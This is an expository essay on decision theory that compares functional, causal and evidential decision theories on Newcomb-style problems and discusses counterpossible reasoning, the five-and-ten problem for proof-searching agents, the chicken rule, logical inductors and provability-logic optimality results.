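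Suppose a childless life is worth 100, a life with children 40 and nonexistence 0, and let *s* be the chance that the father's decision would have matched the son's. Under FDT, having children is worth 40 and not having them is worth 100(1 − *s*), so FDT recommends having children when *s* exceeds 0.6. Under CDT, not having them is worth 100, so CDT recommends against having children whatever *s* is. A defender of FDT might reply that sons who would refuse seldom exist to enjoy their better lives, or that a father with different beliefs was not running the same computation. The second reply may be right about real fathers and sons, but nobody can say what *s* should be without a theory of similarity.

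### Predictors who go by a trait

Newcomb's predictor might know nothing about how the agent reasons. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor bases her forecast on nationality. Suppose that 80% of Scots and 20% of the English take one box, and that she fills the opaque box only for Scots. She is right 80% of the time, but no individual's decision affects her forecast, so FDT takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If he is right, FDT takes both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it, even though the intuition in favor of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her forecast.

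The intuition may depend on the predictor's method more than he allows. A Scot who knows how this predictor works already knows that her box is full. Her choice tells her nothing more about it, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she knows only that the predictor is right 80% of the time, she has to consider several possible methods. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor models her reasoning, with 80% accuracy for either choice, and otherwise assumes that the forecast is independent of her reasoning. In the first case, a − b is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and in the second it is 0. The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, which is six times the minimum for FDT to recommend taking one box.

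Demski also questions whether FDT should take one box in every such case. He suggests that some Newcomb problems are "evidential" without being "functional", meaning that the choice is evidence about the forecast but the forecast does not depend on the decision function. He adds that even a forecast based on a trait can depend somewhat on the decision function. Suppose the agent is a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the agent's reasoning had led to one box instead, the other readers might have taken one box too.

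How much this matters depends on how the predictor uses her statistics. If she fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, then a − b is 0.1, and one-boxing is better by $99,000. If she fills it only when most Scots take one box, the readers matter only if they change what the majority does, and one-boxing is better only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 1,000. Demski concedes that FDT probably takes both boxes more often than its supporters would like. He treats this as another requirement that an account of dependence must meet, which is reasonable for a design project but does not yet settle what the agent should do.

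### A lesion that works through the decision itself

Skyrms's smoking lesion, from 1980, is the variant of the gum problem that philosophers discuss most. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion have a 1% risk. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and survival is worth $1,000,000. If the agent's choice reveals whether it has the lesion, refraining is worth $990,000 under EDT and smoking $11,000. FDT holds the probability of the lesion fixed. If that probability is one half, and people without the lesion refrain, smoking is worth $500,500 under FDT and refraining $500,000.

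The lesion influences the decision procedure but, unlike the predictor, does not depend on what the procedure decides. Yudkowsky's answer in the gum problem was that the gene selects a computation without changing its output. But this is true of every influence on an agent, because a mathematical function cannot change and we can always describe an upbringing or a blow to the head as selecting a different one. The answer explains why no arrow runs from the gene to the output. To show that no arrow runs from the output to the gene, we also need the fact that nothing about the gene responds to what the computation returns.

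Yudkowsky's own story puts that fact in doubt. He supposes that natural selection gave carriers of the gene their taste for gum because chewing protected them. If the carriers' ancestors ran the same computation and it had told them to abstain, more of them would have died, and the gene might now be rarer. Let *g* be the agent's probability of having the gene if the carriers' computation returns "chew", and *h* the probability if it returns "abstain". People without the gene abstain either way, so the risks of death are:

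Chew: 0.89g + 0.11(1 − g) = 0.11 + 0.78g

Abstain: 0.99h + 0.11(1 − h) = 0.11 + 0.88h

Abstaining is safer if *h* is less than about 89% of *g*. If *g* is 50%, for example, abstaining is safer when *h* is 44%. This calculation treats ancestors as running the agent's computation, as in Schwarz's case of the father, and it matters only if abscesses killed people before they had children. We can avoid this complication by stipulating that the gene arose by chance. Yudkowsky's answer therefore works for a gene whose presence doesn't depend on the choices it produces, but describing a gene as one that "selects a computation" doesn't guarantee that it meets this condition.

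### Small changes in how a predictor works

MacAskill argues that any line between lesions and predictors will produce arbitrary jumps. Suppose some physical process inclines people to take one box and also puts money in their boxes. An FDT agent will treat this process like the lesion and take both boxes. Now suppose the process works through a helper, who sees that it will make someone a one-boxer and fills that person's box. An FDT agent will presumably take one box. There are many possible cases in between, in which the helper only partly understands what she is doing, or in which the process gradually becomes complicated enough to count as a predictor. At some point, MacAskill says, a tiny physical change would reverse the right choice, which he finds very implausible.

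Adding a person need not change the recommendation. If the helper fills the box of anyone affected by the process, whatever they will decide, then a − b is still zero. If she works out their decisions, a − b is above zero. As she gets better at this, the advantage of one-boxing grows steadily, as it did when a predictor sometimes ran the agent's computation. The recommendation changes abruptly when a − b passes 0.001, but the two choices are equally good at that point, so the agent loses very little by a small error. CDT also has such thresholds. For example, a slight change in the chance of rain can make it worth carrying an umbrella.

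This reply works only if a − b changes gradually. If a forecast depended on the agent's decision only when the predictor ran exactly the same algorithm, the jump would return. Yudkowsky's arrows can be assigned any probability, so dependence can come in degrees, but he gives no general rule for setting those probabilities.

### Which function a physical system computes

MacAskill's deeper objection is that no fact settles whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it means "positive" there, they compute the same function and display the answer differently. MacAskill holds that the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary. It would then also be arbitrary whether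 a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT's recommendations, which depend on this, would be arbitrary too.

Both displays depend on the sum under either interpretation, so the minus sign is not a serious problem. If the sum were different, both displays would be different. A graph can represent this with arrows from one sum to both displays, with a minus sign added before the foreign one. Likewise, if a simulation marks one-boxing with the symbol the agent uses for two-boxing, the predictor can still fill the right boxes.

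A harder problem comes from theories of when a physical system counts as computing something. MacAskill says most of them require only some mapping from physical states to computational states, and one system can have many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm under one of them. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined a different output, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to a choice between boxes.

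Yudkowsky's two calculators suggest a way to exclude such matches. He gave the calculators a common node because someone who had inspected both could still learn about one screen from the other. If someone finds a match between the agent's choice and the economy only by comparing them afterward, the choice will not help anyone predict the economy, so the graph needs no arrow between them. This test makes the graph depend on what a reasoner knows and can work out. Bayesians may accept this, since they already let probabilities vary from one reasoner to another. But two agents with the same evidence could draw different graphs and make opposite choices in Newcomb's problem, and FDT would provide no basis for preferring either graph.

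### What EDT can do without a graph

A designer could avoid these questions by returning to EDT, which needs only probabilities. Its main difficulty was the smoking lesion, and the tickle defence offers a way around it. Suppose that half the population has the lesion. It gives an urge to smoke to 90% of the people who have it, and 10% of the others have the same urge. Of those with the urge, 80% smoke, and of those without it, 20% do. In the whole population, 74% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 26% of people who refrain. But among people with the urge, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. An agent that follows EDT and notices its urge already has this evidence, so its sums change:

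| | Unaware of its urge | Aware of its urge |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $265,800 | $109,000 |
| Refrain | $735,200 | $108,000 |

Once the agent notices the urge, it lowers its estimate of its chance of survival, but it no longer has a reason to refrain. It makes the same choice as CDT without knowing the direction of causation. An EDT design could therefore use self-knowledge in place of part of the search for a causal graph. However, the defence requires the agent to detect whatever links the lesion to its choice, which may be difficult if the link is subtle or the agent cannot inspect its own motives.

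The same reasoning can lead to two-boxing. Suppose that the predictor bases her forecast on the agent's inclination, and that the agent can feel this inclination as well as she can measure it. Among agents with the same inclination, those who take one box and those who take both are equally likely to find box B full, so taking both is better by $1,000. If the predictor instead simulates the whole deliberation, knowing the inclination does not settle what she forecast, because agents with the same inclination may choose differently, and she will have foreseen it. An agent that knows its starting state but has not yet decided is like the inspector of the calculators, and it can still learn something about the forecast from its choice.

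Eells's extended defence, in which the agent keeps reconsidering its tentative decisions, removes this remaining evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the procedure as pushing the probability of one-boxing down to zero, so that an EDT agent no longer considers it. Yudkowsky would like a version of the defence in which the agent chews the gum and also takes only box B. He points out that applying the defence to the gum problem but not to Newcomb's would require a reason for treating them differently, which is what Nozick originally asked for.

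Self-knowledge also fails to help EDT in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sure sign that the house is free of termites, so EDT pays. If 1% of houses have termites, the average results are:

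Owners who pay: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −$10,990

Owners who refuse: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,000

An owner who knows all her own urges will still pay, because the correlation comes from the rule for sending letters. An owner who follows FDT refuses, provided her graph has an arrow from the decision function to the letter but not to the termites.

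## Working out what an output would bring about when the procedure will not give it

Even an agent with a correct graph must evaluate choices it will not make. The homeowner who refuses to pay must work out what would follow if her decision function returned "pay". If that function is a fixed program with fixed inputs, it has only one possible output, so its returning "pay" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7337 (the sum is 7336). Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. FDT needs one for every option the agent rejects, while CDT can do without them because a person's hand could have moved differently without breaking any law of logic.

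### Why conditional probability and implication both fail

EDT calculates conditional probabilities by dividing by the probability of the act. An agent that knows its own program, and every logical consequence of what it knows, gives probability zero to any act the program will not return. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the formula then requires dividing zero by zero. EDT ignores acts of probability zero, but this makes the agent's choice depend on what it already expects to do. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing that a sufficiently extreme prior can make an EDT agent do anything.

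A little uncertainty makes the ratio defined but can give it the wrong value. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is almost sure it will take the $5. It thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and repairs would cost $20. Given that it takes the $10, it expects $10 − $20 = −$10, so it takes the $5. Its beliefs are accurate, since it does take the $10 only when damaged, but they lead it to take the smaller bill. Soares and Fallenstein use a similar case to argue that conditioning can mislead an agent even when the probabilities are well defined, because it takes into account facts about what might lead the agent to act, which are irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

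Logical implication has a different defect. In ordinary logic, "if *a*, then *b*" is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false, so every conditional with a false "if" part is true. Consider two claims about a working calculator:

- If 6288 + 1048 = 7337, the calculator shows 7337.
- If 6288 + 1048 = 7337, the calculator shows 12.

Both claims are provably true. Subtracting 7336 from each side of the false equation gives 0 = 1, and anything follows from a contradiction, a rule called the principle of explosion. An agent that wants to know what depends on the sum needs to accept the first claim and reject the second.

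The standard account of "would" conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, also counts every counterpossible as true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate why many philosophers object. If Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised, but it seems false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Their logic therefore adds worlds in which the laws of logic fail, so that a counterpossible can be false. It treats milder impossibilities, such as gold having atomic number 50, separately because we can still reason about them in the usual way. However, the logic does not give an agent a way to tell which counterpossibles are true. The truth of a conditional depends on which worlds a "selection function" picks out, and the logic only loosely limits that function, so the calculator would show 7337 under one choice of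 function and 12 under another.

Yudkowsky and Soares ran into the same gap when they wrote down FDT. They wanted an operator called "true" that would take a logical sentence and revise the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which the sentence holds. FDT could then maximise

E[V | true(the decision function returns *a*)].

Yudkowsky and Soares left the "true" operator undefined because nobody knew how to define it. Suppose we apply it to the false equation 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Working calculators should then display 7337 for this sum, and presumably 1048 + 6288 should equal 7337 too. It is less clear whether 6288 + 1049 should become 7338. If we keep every rule of arithmetic, we can derive 0 = 1, so the revision has to stop somewhere, and a definition of the operator would have to specify where. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a finished graph instead, which leaves this decision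 to whoever draws the graph's arrows.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Another approach lets the agent prove what its choices lead to. Vladimir Slepnev, building on ideas he shared with Vladimir Nesov, developed such an agent as a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT chooses whole plans instead of single acts, but the simplest form of Slepnev's agent chooses a single act. The world is a program W that returns a payoff, the agent is a program A that runs inside W, and A has the source code of both. A looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to reason about programs.

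```
A():
    for each action a:
        search for a proof that "if A() = a, then W() = u", for some u
    return the action with the highest proved u
```

In Newcomb's problem, W puts $1,000,000 in box B if A() returns "one box" and otherwise leaves it empty. It then pays out whatever A() takes. Slepnev shows in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that PA can prove two conditionals from the text of W alone: if A() returns "one box", the payoff is $1,000,000, and if it returns "both boxes", the payoff is $1,000. An agent that finds these proofs takes one box. It doesn't need to be given a graph, because the proofs use the fact that the prediction and the act both refer to A(). If the predictor's copy of A() is written differently but PA can prove it equivalent, PA can still prove the same conditionals.

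But these conditionals are still ordinary implications, so a proof that the agent will not take an action also proves every conditional about what would happen if it did.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a very simple decision. An agent that wants only money can take either $5 or $10, and it receives the amount it takes.

```
W():
    if A() = 10: return 10
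    if A() = 5: return 5

A():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then W() = x, and if A() = 10 then W() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

If the agent searches long enough for a reason to prefer $5, it takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that PA can prove "if S is provable in PA, then S is true" only for sentences S that PA can already prove. So to show that PA proves S, it is enough to show in PA that S follows from the existence of a proof of S.

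Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then W() = 5, and if A() = 10 then W() = 0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Then the agent will find a proof of S, unless it first finds some other proof with *x* greater than *y*.
3. Either way, A() returns 5.
4. W() therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
5. "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10 then W() = 0" is true, as any conditional with a false "if" part is.
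6. Both halves of S are true. So if S is provable, S is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Every step is valid, and S is true because the agent does not take the $10. But the agent mistakenly treats S as information about what taking the $10 would have brought about. More thinking will not correct this mistake, since choosing the $5 makes S true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof a "spurious proof".

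*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that this kind of argument works only for an agent built to look for one arbitrary sentence, and that it blurs the difference between a proof existing and the agent finding it. Demski and Garrabrant concede part of this, admitting that it is slightly cheating for their agent to take the $10 by default and act only on proofs that favor the $5. An agent that treated both options alike and looked for the shortest proofs first would take the $10, because the legitimate proofs are only a line or two long.

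But honest proofs are not always the shortest. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev supposes that the world program runs a long, complicated calculation before it pays the $10. An honest proof has to follow the calculation to its end, while a spurious proof can ignore that branch of the program and stay about as short as before. So a designer who sensibly tells the agent to start with actions that are easy to reason about could cause the error by accident. If the long branch paid nothing, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and a test would not reveal the fault.

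In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out when an agent without a built-in default goes wrong. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, every payoff for the $10 would be provable, and the agent would record $0. It would then take the $5 and not the $10, as PA had proved. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The argument requires that PA can prove the order of the search, so in this setting the agent goes wrong because it knows how it thinks.

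### Repairs and their costs

Nesov's repair adds a step at the start of the program. If PA proves that A() will not return *a*, the program returns *a* at once. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 would yield $0. PA also proves, from the text of W, that taking the $10 yields $10. Together these imply that the agent does not take the $10, but the agent would take it on finding a proof of that. PA would then have proved something false, which cannot happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. So if PA is sound, the added step never makes the agent return an action, and the agent finds only conditionals that match the payoffs in W and takes the $10.

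Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule, and the design requires reflective consistency. The rule can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the $10 bill is worthless if PA proves that the agent will not take it. PA never proves this, so the bill is worth $10. But PA does prove, again by Löb's theorem, that the agent takes the $10 only if PA proves that it will not. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing, so the agent takes the $5. The chicken rule stops the agent from proving that it will reject an option, but the agent may still evaluate that option as if it would take it only when the rule is triggered.

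A designer can get much the same protection by fixing the order of the search so that the agent tries the best conceivable payoff first for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would record the maximum payoff for taking it and, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this type, no other order guarantees the best result if the designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible. The designer must know the upper limit on payoffs or add an artificial "infinite" payoff to the top of the list. The method relies on the same threat as the chicken rule, so the charge of sabotage applies to it too.

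Both repairs work most neatly with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. It can also determine whether a sentence has a proof, because one can write a program that searches for a proof and stops only if it finds one. Earlier versions of the agent searched for proofs up to some maximum length, which Slepnev disliked because nothing in the decision problem determines what that length should be. The oracle removes the limit and lets the agent rule out every proof about its own choice. The oracle alone does not remove spurious proofs, since Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle and can still take the $5. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer program can do what the oracle does, so nobody can build this agent. The predictor also needs an oracle to work out what the agent will do.

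### Graphs and proofs compared

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein compare the proof-searching agent with one that uses a graph like FDT's. They accept that the proof-searching agent needs an oracle, because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical program. Their main example is again the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

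Like FDT with twins, the graph-based agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. The graph copes with chance as well. If the opponent copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, a graph with an extra random node gives:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

But someone has to draw the graph, which again requires a rule for connecting similar algorithms. The rule is obvious for a program defined as "copy the agent 80% of the time", but Soares and Fallenstein know of none for a program that tends to agree with the agent without ever mentioning it.

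Their proof-based agent needs neither the graph nor the rule. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Against its twin, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. Against the 80% copier, neither action guarantees a particular payoff, so the search finds no proof to act on. The search can also fail if PA is too weak to prove which outcome an action leads to, as may happen when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

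The proof-based method can also give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose a program has three possible outputs, High, Medium and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its only instruction is "return Low". PA proves that the program does not return Medium, so PA also proves that if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3. If the search checks Medium before High, it selects Medium as the program's best option. The best-first order prevents this error when the agent evaluates its own options, but a method that works only in that case probably does not capture what "would" means.

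An agent can prove the right conditionals and still get a result that looks wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither receives anything. The human, who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The agent simulates the human, proves that writing 1 will earn $1 and that any larger number will earn nothing, and writes 1, so it earns less than the human even though it is the better predictor. It treats the 9 as fixed, although the human wrote 9 only because of a general expectation that agents like this one give way.

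### Probabilities for logical statements

An agent needs probabilities for logical statements to deal with chance and with sentences it cannot prove or disprove. The inspector used such probabilities when he gave each of two possible products of 678 and 987 a 50% chance of being correct. The agent could then choose the action with the highest expected payoff given "A() = *a*". It would no longer need a proof, but it would again be conditioning on its own action.

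Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine two standards for how closely these probabilities should follow logic. The stricter one gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no computer can calculate them. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The weaker standard requires probability 1 only for what PA can prove, and allows other sentences to have it too. None of the probabilities that meet it are computable, but some are "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right value, though no one can tell at any stage how close the latest guess is.

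For decision theory, even the weaker standard is too strict. PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that stops, by tracing its steps. Both standards therefore give probability 1 to what the agent will do and 0 to everything else, so the agent again divides zero by zero when it evaluates any other action. An agent with an oracle and the chicken rule can avoid this, because PA cannot settle its choice. Any other agent has to give nonzero probability to some sentences that PA refutes, as the inspector did with the wrong product. The chicken rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. Benson-Tilsen considers telling an agent to take any action with probability zero, and warns that in one leading framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

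Logical inductors are a computable alternative. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. It sets the probabilities as prices in a betting market, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The probabilities can lag behind what is provable, so an agent that uses a logical inductor can be unsure of its own output.

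Yet *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds spurious conditionals here too. A trader bets that an action would turn out badly if the agent took it. The resulting price leads the agent to avoid the action, so the bet is never settled. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The usual remedy, which the post likens to the chicken rule, is to make the agent occasionally try every action at random. An agent that takes the $10 in one round in a hundred will see that it pays $10.

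Demski and Garrabrant doubt that such trials always show what an output would bring about. They imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. The interviewer may still hire a candidate who would steal only in a rare random trial, so the trial makes stealing look profitable, even though a candidate who stole routinely would not get the job. Random trials show what follows from an act that nobody could predict, so they may be a poor guide for FDT, which was designed for acts that others predict.

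Work in 2025 on universal artificial intelligence approaches the problem through self-prediction. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment but treats itself as outside them all. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and each prediction can serve as evidence for the other. An agent that meets a similar agent can therefore use its model of itself to predict the other's behavior. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) investigates versions of AIXI that explain actions by the same rules as observations, and notes that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers. Self-prediction can leave an agent unsure what it will do, so that the conditional probabilities are defined.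 But these are still the probabilities EDT uses, and self-prediction alone does not stop an agent from reasoning like the one that associated the $10 with cosmic rays.

FDT requires a way to work out what an output would bring about when the procedure will not give it, and no existing account provides one. The proof-searching agent with the chicken rule comes closest. Under suitable conditions one can prove that it chooses well, but it is uncomputable and has no general method for handling chance. The computable alternatives assign a value to every option but do not ensure that the value is correct.

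An onlooker can avoid this problem by replacing the agent in the world with a different program that takes the $10 and seeing what it earns. Benson-Tilsen observes that the agent could reason the same way about programs other than itself and get the payoffs right. However, the world program would have to mark where the agent goes, including every place where a copy or a predictor uses its code. Demski and Garrabrant remark that dividing the world into an agent and a hole of the right shape is "most of the work".

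## Proving that a theory does best on the whole class

Once a decision problem is written as a world program with a slot for an agent, we can put different agents in the slot and compare what they earn. No agent earns more than Gloria on a decision-determined problem, but she starts with a correct map from decision types to outcomes. We need a separate proof that an agent does best when it has to work out the map for itself, and the most natural version of that claim is false.

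### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader might pay $1,000,000 only to agents that follow EDT. They therefore compare theories on "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in the problem at hand. They think FDT does better than CDT and EDT on these problems, and they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse than another theory.

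In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that poses a problem for the definition. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses and agents that follow other theories may win, even though the punishment depends only on what each player does. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with a CDT agent's result in the same game played with a copy of the CDT agent. But they know of no general way to translate a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

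Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that the definition favors the right problems. In his game Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks the player would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this game, so people who would take one box in the original get $1,000 and people who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than Newcomb's problem. One difference is that the payoff depends on what the player would do in a different problem, which is why the definition excludes the game. But a CDT agent can still ask why theories should be judged by the problems that remain.

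In his review of FDT, Schwarz adds that the words "depends on" hide the original dispute. A defender of CDT will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. A defender of EDT will interpret "depends on" evidentially, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT.

### Extensional problems

A formal definition avoids the phrase by asking only whether agents that act alike get the same outcome. It uses provability logic, a system for reasoning about what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had used this logic to study programs that read one another's source code before they play. The symbols are:

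- □X: PA proves X
- ¬X: X is false
- X → Y: if X, then Y
- X ↔ Y: X and Y are both true or both false
- ⊥: a contradiction, such as 0 = 1
- GL ⊢ X: the rules of provability logic, known as GL after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, prove X

For example, ¬□⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove this sentence only if it is false.

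In this setting an agent is a list of sentences, one for each action, exactly one of which is true. A decision problem P takes the agent's list *a* and returns a similar list P(a) with one sentence for each outcome. The problem is provably extensional if, for any agents *a* and *b*,

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

One can prove that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. A decision theory is a rule that turns a problem into an action, and it may mention the outcomes only inside the provability operator □. The agent can therefore prove things about the world program but cannot run it. Running it would never finish, because the world program would run the agent, which would run the world program again. A theorem about fixed points ensures that every theory takes exactly one action on every problem.

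Newcomb's problem is extensional if the predictor runs the agent's program. It is no longer provably extensional if the predictor fills box B only when PA proves that the agent will take one box. Compare an agent that always takes only box B with an agent that does so if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both take only box B. PA can prove this about the first agent but not the second, so the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing.

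### Problems built to defeat a given theory

Restricting the class to extensional problems is not enough for one theory to do best on all of them. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone, 2012) includes an example in which the predictor truthfully says that she has already simulated a TDT agent in this same situation, and that she filled box B if the simulated agent took only that box. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulation's, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that box B is full, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If box A held nearly $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, the other agents would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

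The gap is larger with ten boxes, of which the player may take only one. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. A TDT agent does best by choosing at random, which gives it a 10% chance of the money. Everyone else can see that this creates a tie, so the money is in box 1. This version also defeats a theory that relies on a coin toss the predictor cannot foresee.

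Benja Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem of provability logic. For any theory T in this setting, Fallenstein constructs an extensional problem that gives the best outcome to agents that act differently from T on that problem, and the second-best to agents that act as T does. So T gets the second-best outcome, and some very simple rival gets the best.

The proof-searching agent, in the version that tries the best outcomes first, provides a small instance. Put it in front of a machine with a left and a right button. The machine works out which button this agent presses here, pays $50 to anyone who presses the same button and pays $100 to anyone who presses the other. If the agent tries "left" before "right" for each outcome, we can work out what it does:

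1. PA proves that the agent gets $50, because the agent always presses the same button as itself.
2. Suppose PA also proved "if the agent presses left, it gets $100". PA would then prove that the agent does not press left, but on finding the proof the agent would press left. PA proves only true sentences, so no such proof exists. The same argument rules out a proof that pressing right yields $100.
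3. The agent moves on to $50, finds a proof that pressing left yields $50, and presses left.

Since the agent presses left, the right button pays $100 to anybody who presses it. A program that always presses right therefore does better without any reasoning.

The construction also limits Gloria's guarantee to problems for which a correct map can exist. If a machine pays more for acting differently from Gloria, nobody can give her a correct map of it, because she will press whichever button her map marks as better, and pressing that button makes it the worse one.

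Commenters on drnickbone's post tried to show that his problems are unfair. One commenter imagined TDT-prime, which is identical to TDT except for an irrelevant detail that lets it distinguish itself from the simulated agent. TDT-prime can take both boxes and collect $1,001,000, which suggests that TDT loses because of which theory it is rather than how it decides. But TDT-prime will lose in a similar problem that simulates it instead of TDT.

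Another commenter used a coin flip to remove the apparent discrimination. If the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates a CDT agent, and if it lands tails, a TDT agent. She fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000. The TDT agent would do worse by imitating the CDT agent, because box B would then always be empty and each would get $1,000. The CDT agent earns more than its rival but still chooses badly by the standard of what it could have earned. If CDT recommended one box, both simulations would take one box, and the CDT agent would get $1,000,000.

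*Identity and quining in UDT* separates these standards in a similar way. It questions whether an agent should identify itself with everything that shares its source code, and studies an "anti-Newcomb problem" in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent instead of the player. In a discussion of the post, the proposed alternative, XDT, gets $1,001,000 in this problem while UDT gets $1,000,000. When the predictor simulates XDT instead, XDT gets only $1,000, but no other theory could get more because box B is empty.

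### What an optimality theorem can promise

Fallenstein also proved a positive result. For every provably extensional problem, one can add a finite number of true axioms to PA so that the proof-searching agent gets the best outcome available to anyone. The axioms can simply state the correct map, with one sentence for each action *i* saying that an agent that takes *i* gets the outcome f(i). The proof is short:

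1. Let *b* be an action with the best outcome. The new axioms state that an agent that takes *b* gets f(b).
2. The problem is extensional, so the agent can prove "if I take *b*, I get f(b)".
3. The agent searches from the best outcome down, so it either finds this proof or stops earlier at a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good.
4. The axioms are true and PA is sound, so whatever outcome the agent has proved is the one it gets.

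*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version that assumes less than this one, which may seem to give the agent the answer. On any provably extensional problem, the agent does at least as well as any rival theory whose action and outcome can be proved from the agent's axioms. By extensionality, the agent can prove that the same action would bring it the same outcome, so it settles for nothing worse.

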